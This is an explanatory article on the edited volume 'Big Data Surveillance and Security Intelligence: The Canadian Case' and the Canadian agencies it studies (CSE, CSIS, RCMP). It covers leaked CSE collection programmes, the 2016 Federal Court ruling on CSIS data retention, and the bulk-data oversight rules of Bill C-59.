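# Big Data Surveillance and Security Intelligence: The Canadian Case (2021)

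## The book, the agencies it studies and the law of its time

*Big Data Surveillance and Security Intelligence: The Canadian Case* is a collection of fourteen chapters on how Canada's security agencies gather and analyse very large amounts of data, and how law and public pressure might restrain them. David Lyon and David Murakami Wood, both in the sociology department at Queen's University in Ontario when the project began, edited it for UBC Press. The hardback and ebook came out in December 2020 and the paperback in August 2021, so the book is cited with either year.

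The book mainly studies three Canadian federal agencies. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is responsible for cyber defence and signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats to the security of Canada. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is the federal police force. According to the publisher's summary, all three face "seemingly incompatible demands" to extend their surveillance and their powers to disrupt threats while becoming more accountable.

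The chapters fall into five parts:

- *Understanding Surveillance, Security, and Big Data*: Midori Ogasawara interviews Edward Snowden and Mark Klein, two American whistleblowers; Christopher Prince writes on surveillance law, Stéphane Leman-Langlois on big data and terrorism, and Anthony Amicelle and David Grondin on financial surveillance.
- *Big Data Surveillance and Signals Intelligence in Canadian Security Organizations*: Bill Robinson's *From 1967 to 2017* covers the history of CSE. Scott Thompson and Lyon write on a "new analytic model" in national security, and Andrew Clement on CSE's capacity to intercept Canadians' internet traffic.
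- *Legal Challenges to Big Data Surveillance in Canada*: Micheal Vonn takes CSIS's bulk data holdings. Craig Forcese takes judicialization, the placing of intelligence work under approval by judges or judge-like officers. Carrie Sanders and Janet Chan write on police use of data analytics.
- *Resistance to Big Data Surveillance*: Tim McSorley and Xan Dagenais cover popular resistance since 2001, and Jeffrey Monaghan and Valerie Steeves the protests against an anti-terrorism bill of 2015.
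- *Policy and Technical Challenges of Big Data Surveillance*: Christopher Parsons and Adam Molnar write on horizontal accountability, which means answering to the public and outside groups as distinct from ministers and Parliament. Clement, Jillian Harkness and George Raine write on metadata, the data about a communication (who, when, where, by which device) as distinct from its content.

Holly Porteous wrote the afterword.

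### From a research grant to a book

The book grew out of a research project funded by the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal body. In September 2015 the council awarded $2.5 million to Lyon and the Surveillance Studies Centre at Queen's, with Murakami Wood as co-applicant. Craig (2015), in *Surveillance Studies Centre awarded $2.5 million SSHRC grant*, lists among the partners the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator, and the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a campaigning coalition. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association was also a partner. McSorley and Dagenais work for the coalition and Vonn was the association's policy director. Campaigners therefore helped to make the book as members of the project, and its critical stance towards the agencies is unsurprising.

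In October 2017 the project held a workshop at the University of Ottawa, "Security Intelligence & Surveillance in the Big Data Age". At least one chapter began there as a conference paper, since Parsons announced in *Horizontal Accountability and Signals Intelligence* that he and Molnar would present theirs. The government had tabled Bill C-59, a broad rewrite of national security law, four months before the workshop, and Parliament did not pass it until June 2019. Parsons and Molnar were therefore writing about "proposed changes" to the supervision of CSE, which in their judgment would not clearly repair the gaps they had found. The book appeared eighteen months after the bill became law, so the contributors had time to revise, though two chapter titles still refer to the bill. A workshop draft is good evidence of what its authors expected from C-59, but not of how the law has worked since.

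The launch took place online during the COVID-19 pandemic. ICLMG's *Book Launch* lists seven editors and contributors on the panel, who were also to relate their findings to the pandemic. The book's sales listing quotes three favourable reviews, though such a listing is unlikely to include objections. Friesen, in the *Canadian Law Library Review*, thought the book met a need because information about the Canadian context is "relatively scarce", and Costen, in *The Sidebar*, called it "essential and revealing". A third reviewer found Lyon and Murakami Wood's volume "a dark book, but one which should be read."

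### What "big data" means here

"Big data is more than just 'more data'", Vonn said in BCCLA's *BC Civil Liberties joins major research project on surveillance*. She put more weight on how organizations link the data and analyse it in ways nobody had tried before. Her examples ranged from apps that claim to rate a person's credit by their Facebook friends to "risk scoring" for national security. The Surveillance Studies Centre's *Beyond Big Data Surveillance* describes the project's subject in similar terms, as systems that take in huge amounts of data, then store, combine and analyse it to find patterns useful for security, marketing and government.

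Lyon told Craig he worried about the end of that process, when analysts infer things about people and others take the inferences to be correct. A prediction that someone will become a terrorist, for example, can change how officials treat that person before the person has done anything.

The book's larger claim is that security agencies have made a "profound shift" towards big data methods. This shift can be seen as a reversal in the order of work. In a conventional investigation, officers start with a reason to suspect someone, obtain authority to watch that person, and then collect information. With big data, an agency first collects records on a great many people, most of whom nobody suspects, and then searches the records for patterns or connections to find suspects. A legal authority to obtain data in this way is called a bulk power.

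That reversal creates difficulties for the law as well as for privacy. A judge considering a wiretap warrant can ask why the agency wants to listen to a particular person, but bulk collection takes place before there is a particular person to ask about. It also affects more people. Lyon described the new questions about privacy as involving "all of us, not just those we imagine are the usual suspects."

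Lyon had connected big data with intelligence work before the grant. *Surveillance, Snowden, and Big Data* (Lyon, 2014) used Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the ambiguous role of internet companies, to examine the problems of big data generally.

### From Soviet radio to the internet

Of the contributors, Robinson, who runs a blog devoted to CSE, has the most to say about how new the shift is. His chapter covers the fifty years to 2017. He had already written a shorter history, starting in 1946, for the agency's seventieth anniversary. The intelligence scholar Wesley Wark still recommended that history as "excellent" when the agency turned eighty (Wark, in *The Communications Security Establishment turns 80*).

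That shorter history, Robinson's *Marking 70 years of eavesdropping in Canada* (2016), begins with 62 civilians on the top floor of a Catholic boys' school in Ottawa. They formed the Communications Branch of the National Research Council, now CSE, which was a junior partner in an intelligence alliance from the start. Canada contributed intercept stations and analysis to a pool that the United States and Britain led, and received far more intelligence than it could have gathered alone. With Australia and New Zealand, the alliance became the Five Eyes.

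In 1948 the allies lost access to the most secret Soviet messages and did not regain it for thirty years. They relied instead on unencrypted Soviet messages and on traffic analysis, the study of a message's sender, recipient, length, date and time, which are now called metadata. Canadian analysts worked through masses of low-level teletype and Morse traffic and wrote reports on gold production in Siberia and aircraft factories in Ukraine. By 1957 the agency had largely given up code-breaking.

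The idea of learning from many individually dull records, without reading the contents of messages, is older than the internet. Robinson writes that traffic analysis is back and that its practitioners now call it data mining. In the 1950s the method required people, and the agency tripled in size over the decade to process the material.

| Date | Staff at CSE or its predecessor |
|---|---|
| September 1946 | 62 |
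| 1950 | 200 |
| End of the 1950s | 600 |
| Early 1990s | just over 900 |
| February 2016 | 2,136 |

The move to the internet brought more Canadians' messages into what the agency collected. Soviet air defence radio had carried hardly any. In October 1970, when the separatist Front de libération du Québec kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister, the agency could not help because it had no capability to monitor people in Canada. On the internet, Canadians' traffic travels with everyone else's, and CSE encounters it "even when it is trying not to."

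In the 1990s CSE had no legal authority to intercept communications that might involve Canadians. After the September 11 attacks, Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism Act of 2001, which gave CSE its first statutory mandate. The agency could now intercept the communications of a foreign target abroad even if the other party was Canadian, and it could break into foreign computers to copy their data. Much collection moved to the fibre-optic cables and routers that carry internet traffic, which the agencies tap, sometimes without the owners' cooperation.

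In his *University of Ottawa talk, 23 November* (2016), Robinson put CSE's budget for 2016–17 at $605 million, with about $435 million for signals intelligence and the rest for protecting information systems. Adjusted for inflation, that was 4.5 times the budget before September 2001. The staff had grown 2.3 times, so spending per employee had roughly doubled. CSIS's budget, at $594 million, had grown 2.6 times.

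### What each agency may do, and to whom

When the contributors met in Ottawa, CSE's mandate was to gather foreign intelligence, protect electronic information and systems important to the government, and give technical and operational assistance to federal police and security agencies. Bill C-59 kept these tasks and added two kinds of cyber operation, one to defend important systems and one to disrupt foreign adversaries. In 2016 Robinson had expected that cyber warfare would probably fall to the armed forces, as in the United States, but in 2019 Parliament gave CSE its own offensive power. *The Communications Security Establishment Canada's 80th anniversary* lists the Canadian Armed Forces among the bodies CSE now assists.

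CSE may not direct its foreign intelligence and cybersecurity work at Canadians or at anyone in Canada. Ministers tend to quote this rule as though it settled the question of whether CSE monitors Canadians. Robinson's Ottawa talk set out four ways in which, as the law stood in 2016, it did not:

- The rule covers activities "directed at" particular people. Collecting metadata in bulk has no particular target, so the government considered it permissible even where all the metadata came from people in Canada.
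- CSE may keep some of what it picks up through incidental collection, which means acquiring Canadians' communications while aiming at a foreign target.
- When CSIS or the RCMP has lawful authority to intercept a Canadian, CSE may do the intercepting for them.
- CSE may receive Canadians' communications from its Five Eyes allies, though it may not ask the allies to target Canadians.

Robinson did not think that any of this amounted to unlimited surveillance of the population. Metadata aside, the limited evidence available suggested fairly small amounts of Canadian material. But he also thought the redactions could conceal a surprising amount of lawful surveillance, and he could not say what the government took "directed at" to mean. In 2012 a court rejected a broad reading of the phrase by CSIS, and CSE then changed its practice, which suggests that its own reading had been too broad. He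 expected the agency to obey the law as it understood it, and was more troubled by how much the law might allow.

CSIS, unlike CSE, may target Canadians. Its founding act of 1984 lets it investigate, inside or outside the country, activities that it suspects on reasonable grounds of threatening the security of Canada: espionage and sabotage, covert foreign interference, political violence such as terrorism, and attempts to overthrow the government. It needs a warrant from the Federal Court for wiretaps and other intrusive methods, and its officers cannot arrest anyone. It may also help collect foreign intelligence within Canada, but it may not target Canadians for this purpose.

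The CSIS Act allows CSIS to collect information on threats only to the extent "strictly necessary". This test is hard to meet with big data, because the usual reason to keep so many records is that nobody yet knows which ones will matter. In *Building Haystacks*, West and Forcese argue that the governing law, and at times a strained reading of it, put CSIS under conflicting pressures and led it to keep data in controversial ways.

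### The law, 2013 to 2019

The chapters refer again and again to a few events in six years:

- June 2013: Newspapers begin to publish documents that Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had copied. Some of them concern CSE.
- June 2015: Bill C-51, the Anti-terrorism Act, 2015, becomes law after large protests.
- October 2016: The Federal Court rules that CSIS had unlawfully kept data about people who were not themselves threats.
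- June 2017: The government tables Bill C-59.
- June 2019: Bill C-59 becomes law.

The last of these also replaced most of the bodies that review the agencies. Previously, each reviewer covered one agency and could not follow a file into another, which seriously limited review when CSE was working on behalf of CSIS.

| Body | Period | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Security Intelligence Review Committee | 1984–2019 | Reviewed CSIS's activities and heard complaints about it |
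| CSE Commissioner | 1996–2019 | Checked whether CSE's activities were lawful |
| RCMP complaints commission | Until 2019, for national security matters | Heard complaints about the police |
| National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | Since 2017 | Members of both houses with security clearance review security and intelligence work across government |
| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Since 2019 | Examines the activities of all the agencies after the fact |
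| Intelligence Commissioner | Since 2019 | A retired judge who must approve certain CSE and CSIS authorizations before they take effect |

In the first twenty years of the CSE Commissioner's office, commissioners often reported weaknesses in how CSE protected Canadians' privacy, but according to Robinson they declared only once, in 2015, that it had broken the law. The Commissioner could not have stopped the activity beforehand. Among the bodies in the table, only the Intelligence Commissioner has that power.

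## How the agencies collect data and turn it into suspicion

The work these bodies supervise starts with equipment that copies network traffic. Most public knowledge of CSE's equipment comes from the documents Snowden copied, so it dates from 2013 or earlier. Parsons, who advised journalists on what to publish and withhold, has since summarized the Canadian documents. The slides are full of code names, and he interprets them on a "best-effort basis". No comparable leak exists for CSIS or the RCMP, so outsiders know much less about their methods.

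### Sensors on the cables

In 2011 CSE staff prepared a presentation, *CASCADE Joint Cyber Sensor Architecture*, on the sensors the agency used to watch networks. A sensor is a computer that inspects or copies the traffic passing a point on a network. Some sensors kept everything, including the content of messages, which CSE called "full take". Others produced only metadata. The table combines CSE's slides with Parsons's reading of them.

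| Sensor or programme | Where it sat | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| PHOTONIC PRISM | Government of Canada networks, including the main backbone | Full take, all of it stored |
| EONBLUE | Foreign intelligence collection sites, including satellite interception | Full take at specific sites, plus target detection and metadata |
| INDUCTION | The main cable sites, at gateways between Canadian and foreign networks | Similar to EONBLUE |
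| THIRD-EYE | Selected newer cable sites | Metadata |
| CRUCIBLE | Newly emerging cable sites | Traffic of known targets |
| Collection under warrant | Where CSIS had a warrant to collect foreign intelligence in Canada | Full take |

The sensors looked for targets by comparing traffic with signatures, such as the known traits of a piece of spyware, and by flagging anything that departed from the usual pattern. By November 2010 CSE had more than 200 EONBLUE sensors around the world, which could handle 10 gigabits a second. In another presentation, from 2010 or later, CSE reported processing 125 gigabytes of web metadata an hour. Its cyber defence branch had stored 300 terabytes of full take, equal to months of traffic.

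CASCADE was a project to put the foreign intelligence and cyber defence sensors on one design, so that analysts could use the data from both together. The cyber defence sensors sat on the government's own networks, where they were bound to pick up messages from Canadians. In 2012 CSE signed an agreement with the foreign affairs department under which it would intercept private communications on the department's network and could share with the Five Eyes whatever was relevant to cyber defence. BCCLA released the agreement in 2023 along with thousands of pages of other CSE records.

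CSE's goal for 2015 was to have access, for foreign intelligence, to "all international gateways accessible from Canada". Clement examines in his chapter how much of Canadians' internet traffic CSE can intercept, and the location of these gateways is important evidence. A sensor at the border cannot pick up messages that stay on Canadian cables, but a good deal of traffic between Canadians leaves the country. An email between two Toronto offices may pass through an American exchange and come back, crossing the border twice. Clement and Jonathan Obar wrote about this "boomerang" traffic in their chapter for Geist (2015), *Law, Privacy and Surveillance in Canada in the Post-Snowden Era*. Anything a Canadian sends to a website hosted abroad also crosses the border at least once. If the sensors are where the slides place them, CSE can almost certainly intercept Canadians' traffic, though the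 sensors' location does not show how much of it CSE keeps.

Telephone and internet companies own most of the cables, and Ogasawara's interviews with Snowden and Klein concern the part these companies play in surveillance. Klein, a retired technician at the American company AT&T, revealed in 2006 that it was copying internet traffic into a room in San Francisco that the NSA controlled. The Canadian evidence is thinner. Parsons summarizes the minutes of a Five Eyes meeting in June 2009 at which the agencies discussed "shaping", or steering traffic to where they could collect it. For the NSA this meant targeting routers, while for CSE and its New Zealand counterpart it involved "industry engagement and collection bending". This suggests that CSE relied at least partly on dealings with companies, though none is named in the minutes.

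### When metadata becomes content

Before writing the book's chapter on metadata with Harkness and Raine, Clement presented a conference paper on how the Five Eyes agencies interpret the term. *Big (meta) data and surveillance targeting practices post-Snowden* (Clement, 2016) drew on more than 500 published Snowden documents. It found that the agencies' metadata included far more than the information on the outside of an envelope, to which press reports often compare it. Metadata also suits automated analysis, whereas a person usually has to read or listen to content. Clement argued that metadata in bulk can reveal at least as much about someone as the content of their messages, so the law should protect it as personal information.

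CSE's monitoring of file-sharing sites fits his argument well. Under its LEVITATION programme, the agency looked for the web addresses of particular files and for search terms. A web address is technically routing information, but the address of a document shows what somebody was reading.

Clement's claim is about metadata in bulk, though. The record of a single phone call still reveals much less than a recording of the call, so the old distinction between metadata and content makes some sense there. It makes very little sense for the millions of records that CSE collects.

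CSE also gives some ordinary words a narrow meaning. According to BCCLA, the agency counts a communication as "intercepted" only after selecting it by specific criteria and sending it to a store of traffic. Copying an instant message as it crosses the internet counts only as "collection". The Criminal Code's definition of interception includes recording or acquiring a communication, so anyone who understands the word in its usual sense will think an official assurance about interception covers more than it does.

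### The airport Wi-Fi exercise

The fullest public example of what CSE could do with metadata is a May 2012 presentation, *IP Profiling Analytics & Mission Impacts*. CBC reported on it on 30 January 2014 under the headline "CSEC used airport Wi-Fi to track Canadian travellers" (CSEC was the agency's name at the time).

The analysts wanted to solve a practical problem. CSE may see a foreign target's device appear at an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, without knowing whether the address belongs to a hotel, an airport or a private home. They tried to work this out from the behaviour of all the devices that used an address. The method went roughly as follows:

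1. They took two weeks of metadata on devices that had used the Wi-Fi at Toronto's Pearson airport. The length of the sample comes from a post on Robinson's blog, Lux Ex Umbra's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 annual report* (2025).
2. They looked for other addresses at which the same devices had appeared before and afterwards. The places in the study included hotels, internet cafés, conference centres, libraries and businesses, according to Parsons.
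3. They described the typical pattern of use at each kind of place. An airport, for instance, might show a great many devices for an hour or two each, and a hotel fewer devices for a night or two.
4. An analyst could then compare an unknown address elsewhere in the world with these patterns and estimate what kind of place it was.

CSE later said it had used a Canadian airport because its analysts needed a network whose details they could check against public, geographically accurate information to know whether the model was right. The analysts also tested a way to link people to phone calls. By matching landline calls with web cookies, the small files websites use to recognize a browser, CSE and its allies could estimate who had made a call.

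Critics in the media and in Parliament accused CSE of mass surveillance and of breaking the rule against directing its work at Canadians. The Intercept's *CSE "Speaking Points"* (2015) reproduces CSE's prepared answers. CSE maintained that the exercise built a mathematical model from "a snapshot of historical metadata from the global internet". It said that the exercise collected nothing by monitoring an airport, used no private communications and identified no Canadian or person in Canada. CSE's chief told a Senate committee that the sole purpose was to find legitimate foreign targets. CSE also said that the CSE Commissioner had examined the exercise and publicly confirmed that it tracked nobody in Canada.

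The statement about the airport may well be accurate, but it leaves much of the criticism unanswered. CSE did not need equipment at Pearson if it already held metadata from the wider internet and could pick out the records with the airport's address. Whether CSE tracked anyone depends on what "tracked" means. The analysts followed devices from place to place, and everyone who had joined the airport's Wi-Fi was in Canada at the time. CSE's defence is that it attached no names to the devices. That does limit the harm, but the technique was meant to help identify people once CSE used it on foreign targets.

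Robinson also points out on Lux Ex Umbra that CSE then had no explicit legal authority to collect and use metadata related to Canadians. This was a main issue in the lawsuit that BCCLA had started in 2013.

### From stored data to a suspect

Thompson and Lyon's chapter deals with the next stage, in which analysts explore stored data for patterns under what the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) called its "New Analytic Model". CSE slides show a similar approach in cyber defence. In 2010 the agency set up a team to look for threats that nobody had yet reported. It called this "hunting", as opposed to the "firefighting" of responding to incidents. An analyst formed a hypothesis about what an intruder might do, searched the data for evidence, revised the hypothesis and searched again.

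This method works only if the data is still there to search. The team kept complete copies of traffic bound for the government for days to months, and metadata for months to years. In 2024 a CSE adviser told a parliamentary committee that the agency kept data for a year at most if it was "not particularly useful".

The team's main difficulty was having too much data. At a 2010 workshop, participants worked on predicting which email attachments were malicious. According to Parsons, this reduced the data they had to retain by 85 percent but lost 1 to 3 percent of the interesting emails. This is some evidence that an agency doesn't have to keep everything in case it proves useful, at least for a problem as well defined as malicious attachments.

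Under LEVITATION, CSE monitored what people read by searching records of their downloads. A source known only by the code name ATOMIC BANJO supplied records of 10 to 15 million downloads a day from 102 file-sharing sites. CSE compared these with a list of about 2,200 web addresses of suspicious documents and found around 350 downloads of interest a month, or about one in a million.

For each of these downloads, analysts checked whether the Five Eyes had seen the same IP address in the five hours before or after. If so, they searched American and British databases for cookies and other identifiers that would show who had probably been using it, which could turn a person nobody had suspected into a named lead.

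The programme had at least one success. Yang's *CSE and Project LEVITATION* reports that the programme led analysts to a document setting out the hostage strategy of al-Qaeda's North African branch. But a match shows only that someone at an IP address downloaded a file, and journalists and scholars also read such documents.

### Rare threats and false alarms

Prediction is harder than matching downloads against a list. Leman-Langlois, in *Big Data against Terrorism*, takes up the use of data for which the difficulty is most severe, because terrorists are so rare. An invented example illustrates it. Suppose that a country of 40 million people contains 400 terrorists, and that a test flags 99 percent of terrorists and only 1 percent of everyone else. This is far better than any real test is likely to be. The chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is

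(terrorists flagged) ÷ (terrorists flagged + others flagged) = 396 ÷ (396 + 399,996),

or about one in a thousand. The test is accurate about individuals, but the innocent outnumber the guilty by so much that even a small error rate produces a crowd of suspects.

A defender of the method could reply that nobody would arrest people on the strength of one test. Officials would use it to decide whom to examine next. If they then applied a second and a third test of the same quality, the numbers would change as follows:

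| After | Terrorists still flagged | Others still flagged | Terrorists' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 396 | about 400,000 | 0.1% |
| Second test | 392 | about 4,000 | 9% |
| Third test | 388 | about 40 | 91% |

The reply depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes, and in practice they often will not. Someone who visits relatives in a war zone may have unusual travel, phone calls and bank transfers for the same innocent reason, and so fail all three tests. The second test also still requires officials to look more closely at 400,000 people who have done nothing wrong.

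Amicelle and Grondin's chapter covers financial surveillance, where intelligence also passes to bodies outside the security agencies. The records that BCCLA released include an agreement under which CSE gave the Canada Revenue Agency intelligence reports to help it investigate terrorist financing and keep terrorist organizations from gaining charitable status. The revenue agency had to notify CSE before acting on the reports. BCCLA presumes this was to stop targets from learning about CSE's techniques. If so, a charity that lost its status might have had trouble finding out why.

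Police and security staff may not agree on what the technology is for, which is relevant to the difficulties that Sanders and Chan discuss in the Canadian police. *Making Sense of Big Data for Security*, an Australian study, examined how security agents understood the value of big data and how they imagined it would change their work, and found both anxieties and high expectations. Buying large datasets does not give a police force the techniques to analyse them.

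### What came out later

Leaked slides are good evidence that CSE had a technique, but weak evidence that it still uses it. They cannot show whether CSE achieved its plan to reach every international gateway by 2015. They also tend to leave out what happened to data after it was collected. For LEVITATION, Parsons could not tell whether CSE deleted the millions of downloads that matched nothing. Websites also encrypt far more of their traffic now than when the slides were made, which hides the full address of a page from a sensor on a cable.

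The records that BCCLA released in 2023 are better evidence on some of these points, because they include CSE's internal rules and its watchdog's secret reports. The 284 documents, which Robinson obtained through an access to information request, run to more than 4,900 pages and cover roughly the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s. In a 2015 report, the CSE Commissioner wrote that CSE may acquire "unselected" metadata (not filtered for particular targets) "at all SIGINT [signals intelligence] collection apertures for all telecommunications events". The Commissioner added that CSE's collection had strengthened since 2008.

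This supports what the slides suggest about CSE's reach. BCCLA goes further and infers that CSE probably has records of Canadians' use of Google, Facebook and other foreign services. The inference is reasonable, given where the traffic goes, but the documents are heavily redacted and BCCLA was suing the agency.

The records also show that from 2009 CSE ran an automated system that let its Five Eyes allies search its telephone and internet metadata. CSE was supposed to remove anything that identified Canadians, but for five years it did not do so properly. It suspended the sharing in spring 2014. In an October 2015 letter, the Commissioner declared that CSE had broken the law and found that it had "failed to act with due diligence". CSE could not supply the details needed to determine how many people this affected. Only months before that letter, The Intercept had published speaking points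 in which CSE stated that the Commissioner had never found it to have acted unlawfully.

The Commissioner recommended that CSE gather statistics on how many of Canadians' private communications its allies had accessed. CSE refused, saying the reporting would be too onerous for the allies.

Robinson's July 2025 post on Lux Ex Umbra gives the most detailed account of the period since the book. He writes that CSE intercepts fibre-optic cables mainly where they enter and leave Canada, to reduce how much traffic it collects with Canadians at both ends. Its systems still take in all the metadata that passes through them, including very large amounts with a Canadian at one end and, because of boomerang routing, a great deal with Canadians at both. Once CSE recognizes this material as Canadian, it must limit how it keeps and uses it.

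In April 2024 the Intelligence Commissioner declined to approve a class of CSE activities that included research, partly because it was unclear what would happen to information about Canadians. Robinson makes clear that he is guessing, but he thinks CSE may have wanted to develop new techniques on metadata containing such information, much as it had with the airport data in 2012. The published decision leaves out the details that would confirm this.

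Between 2020 and 2023, CSE again gave foreign partners information without properly removing details about Canadians, and later sought assurances that the partners had deleted them. Robinson doubts that the information was metadata, since CSE did not resume sharing metadata with its allies until January 2023.

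## Who may authorize the use of bulk data

In Canada, a warrant usually authorizes a search. Section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, protects against unreasonable search and seizure. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), the Supreme Court took this to mean that an independent person able to act as a judge should normally approve a search beforehand, after weighing the state's reasons against the intrusion on a particular person.

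With bulk collection there is no particular person to consider. Forcese (2018), in *The Judicialization of Bulk Powers for Intelligence Agencies*, called bulk powers "irreconcilable with the requirements of classic warrants". He gave this talk, on the same subject as his chapter, in February 2018, while Parliament was debating Bill C-59. He took the word "judicialization" from Jim Judd, a former director of CSIS who had misgivings about the trend. The trend is fairly recent. In the 1950s Prime Minister Louis St Laurent issued national security wiretap warrants himself, at his own discretion.

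### The 2016 ruling

In April 2006 CSIS set up the Operational Data Analysis Centre to search its accumulated data by computer. Some of the data came from wiretaps that the Federal Court had authorized, and wiretaps always pick up bystanders. In an example from West and Forcese, a target phones a pizzeria and CSIS also records the employee who takes the order.

CSIS routinely destroyed the content of such conversations after judging them irrelevant. But it kept the metadata, which it called "associated data", indefinitely because it "may assist" a later investigation. The judges who issued the warrants did not know the full extent of this practice. The Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC), which reviewed CSIS at the time, recommended in its 2014–15 annual report that CSIS tell them, but CSIS refused. The judges learned of this from the published report and called a hearing before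 all the members of the court who handled CSIS warrants.

Justice Noël's judgment depended on the words "strictly necessary" in section 12 of the CSIS Act, which sets out CSIS's power to investigate threats. CSIS had applied a looser test to what it kept than to what it collected. Noël held that the strict test governed both, since CSIS could keep only what it was entitled to collect. Information about bystanders was a by-product of the wiretap, and collecting it had never been strictly necessary. CSIS could hold it briefly to check whether it related to a threat, a prosecution, national defence or international affairs, and had to destroy it if it did not. CSIS had therefore been keeping data unlawfully for about ten years.

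Noël did not decide whether the practice also breached the Charter. He accepted evidence that the analysis had produced some useful leads and said that the Act was "showing its age".

The reasoning applied to much more than wiretaps. West and Forcese observe that, taken to its logical extreme, it would have stopped CSIS from keeping a copy of an online phone directory. Yet CSIS had to keep a great deal of information about its targets. In 2008 the Supreme Court had faulted it for destroying interview notes that a man facing removal from Canada needed to contest the case against him. CSIS could therefore build large files on people it already suspected, but could not keep the data it would need to identify new suspects.

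### Vonn's defence of the strict test

In her testimony on Bill C-59, Vonn discussed CSIS's bulk holdings, the subject of her chapter (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #93 for Public Safety and National Security*). She had feared that the government would respond to the scandal by making CSIS's unlawful practices lawful, and she thought the bill more or less did that.

Her main evidence was SIRC's first audit of the bulk datasets. The Tyee's *Curb Spying on Canadians* (2016), a reprinted BCCLA paper, describes the two kinds of dataset SIRC found. CSIS called some "referential", meaning that they came from open sources, and argued that no test applied to these because it did not legally "collect" them. SIRC did not accept that all of them were really public. CSIS agreed that the rest had to be strictly necessary, but SIRC found no evidence that it had properly considered whether they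 were. SIRC called for CSIS to stop acquiring bulk datasets until it had a system for checking that it was complying with the law. Even after the court's ruling, SIRC "saw no evidence" that CSIS had changed its procedures for bulk datasets, according to iNFOnews' *CSIS risks privacy of innocent people despite scathing court ruling*.

Vonn concluded that the standard was sound and that CSIS had ignored it. SIRC believed CSIS could acquire bulk data under the strict test if it met three conditions: a clear connection to a threat, no less intrusive means, and an objective assessment of the data's intelligence value. Vonn wanted these conditions written into the Act. C-59 instead let CSIS acquire data about Canadians if the results of searching it "could be relevant", and let a judge approve keeping it if it was "likely to assist". She thought the judge's approval only compounded the effect of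 the low standards that came before it.

Relying on SIRC here is difficult because it carried out the audit in 2015, before the court had interpreted "strictly necessary". The three conditions might also have ruled out the search for unknown threats altogether, since a dataset with a clear connection to a threat is mostly useful for following up threats that CSIS already knows about.

BCCLA would not have regretted this, since it doubted that such profiling works. The evidence is mixed. SIRC was still sceptical of the datasets' operational value in 2017–18, though CSIS disputed SIRC's methods. West and Forcese put more weight on a 2016 review by David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism law, who studied cases from the British agencies and found "unequivocal evidence" that bulk personal datasets were valuable. His review is a good reason to think the method can work,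 but because the cases were British, it is a weaker reason to think CSIS could make it work.

### How CSIS gets permission for a dataset

Parliament kept the lower thresholds and surrounded them with approvals. The rules cover any electronic collection of personal information on a common subject that does not "directly and immediately" relate to a threat. Suppose that a federal department offers CSIS a list of several thousand travellers, most of them Canadian. Under the rules as they came into force in 2019, the list would go through these steps:

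1. **Class.** The list must belong to a class of datasets that the Minister of Public Safety has approved for up to a year. The Intelligence Commissioner must have found the minister's decision reasonable.
2. **Ingestion.** CSIS may take in the list if it is satisfied that the list is relevant to its duties.
3. **Vetting.** Within 90 days, a specially designated employee confirms that the list is Canadian and fits the class. The employee must delete irrelevant personal details, private medical information and anything covered by lawyer-client privilege. Nobody may search the list for intelligence in this period, except in an emergency that the CSIS director and the Commissioner have both approved.
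4. **Retention.** The minister approves an application to the Federal Court, where a judge decides whether the list is likely to assist CSIS. The judge can attach conditions and allow CSIS to keep it for up to two years, after which CSIS can reapply.
5. **Use.** Designated employees may look up a person (a "query") or run a computer analysis across the data ("exploitation"). For threat investigations, this must be strictly necessary.
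6. **Results.** CSIS's investigators receive only the results that meet the same test, and CSIS destroys the others. It must record its reasons, and NSIRA can refer a search it thinks unlawful to the Federal Court.

C-59 thus moved the strict test from when CSIS acquires the data to when CSIS searches it. Civil liberties groups called this mass surveillance. West and Forcese answer that having data is different from watching people if safeguards control who can search it and why. Their argument depends on those safeguards, which are much weaker for two other kinds of dataset.

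| | Canadian | Foreign | Publicly available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Mostly about Canadians or people in Canada | Mostly about non-Canadians abroad | Anything public when CSIS collected it |
| Approval of the class | Minister and Intelligence Commissioner | None | None |
| Permission to keep it | Minister, then Federal Court | Minister or a delegate, then Intelligence Commissioner | None |
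| Time limit | 2 years, renewable | 5 years, renewable | None |
| Permitted searches | Strictly necessary for threat work, or required for foreign intelligence | The same, plus security screening | Any of CSIS's main duties |

In practice the minister's delegate for foreign datasets is the director of CSIS, so the first of the two approvals comes from inside the agency.

### The minister and the Commissioner

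CSE needs authorization because it incidentally collects messages with one end in Canada, and intercepting those without authority is a crime. From 2001, the defence minister could sign authorizations that exempted CSE from this prohibition. Each covered a whole class of activities, and only four were in force in late 2017. The government thought metadata needed no authorization because it did not consider metadata part of a "private communication".

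Forcese (2017), in *Putting the Law to Work for CSE*, told MPs that this arrangement probably violated the Charter because the defence minister is not an independent judge. CSE acquired Canadians' information only incidentally, but it knew in advance that it would do so, and Forcese saw no constitutional exception for incidental collection that an agency can foresee.

BCCLA had been making a similar argument in court since 2013. It sought a declaration that CSE's programmes breached the Charter and orders to stop them, and in a second action it sought damages on behalf of a class of people. Forcese supplied factual background for the litigation. The Federal Court held closed hearings for years. When C-59 replaced the challenged sections, BCCLA withdrew, so no court ruled on whether the old system was constitutional. BCCLA credits its litigation with pushing the government to act. It has an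 interest in saying so, but Forcese also used the lawsuit to argue for reform.

Under the new law, CSE applies in writing to the Minister of National Defence, who may authorize a class of activities if it meets criteria in the Act. The Intelligence Commissioner then decides whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable, and CSE cannot begin until the Commissioner approves. Forcese saw an advantage in giving this review to a retired judge with a permanent staff, who could become expert in CSE's technology. C-59 gave the Commissioner no such role in offensive cyber operations, and Forcese was undecided whether it should.

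Forcese's main complaint was about when CSE would need the minister's authorization. The bill originally required one only for activities that would otherwise break an Act of Parliament. In the government's view, collecting metadata did not break any Act, so CSE could have kept collecting it without involving the Commissioner. Forcese proposed that CSE should also need an authorization whenever it would acquire information in which a Canadian had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

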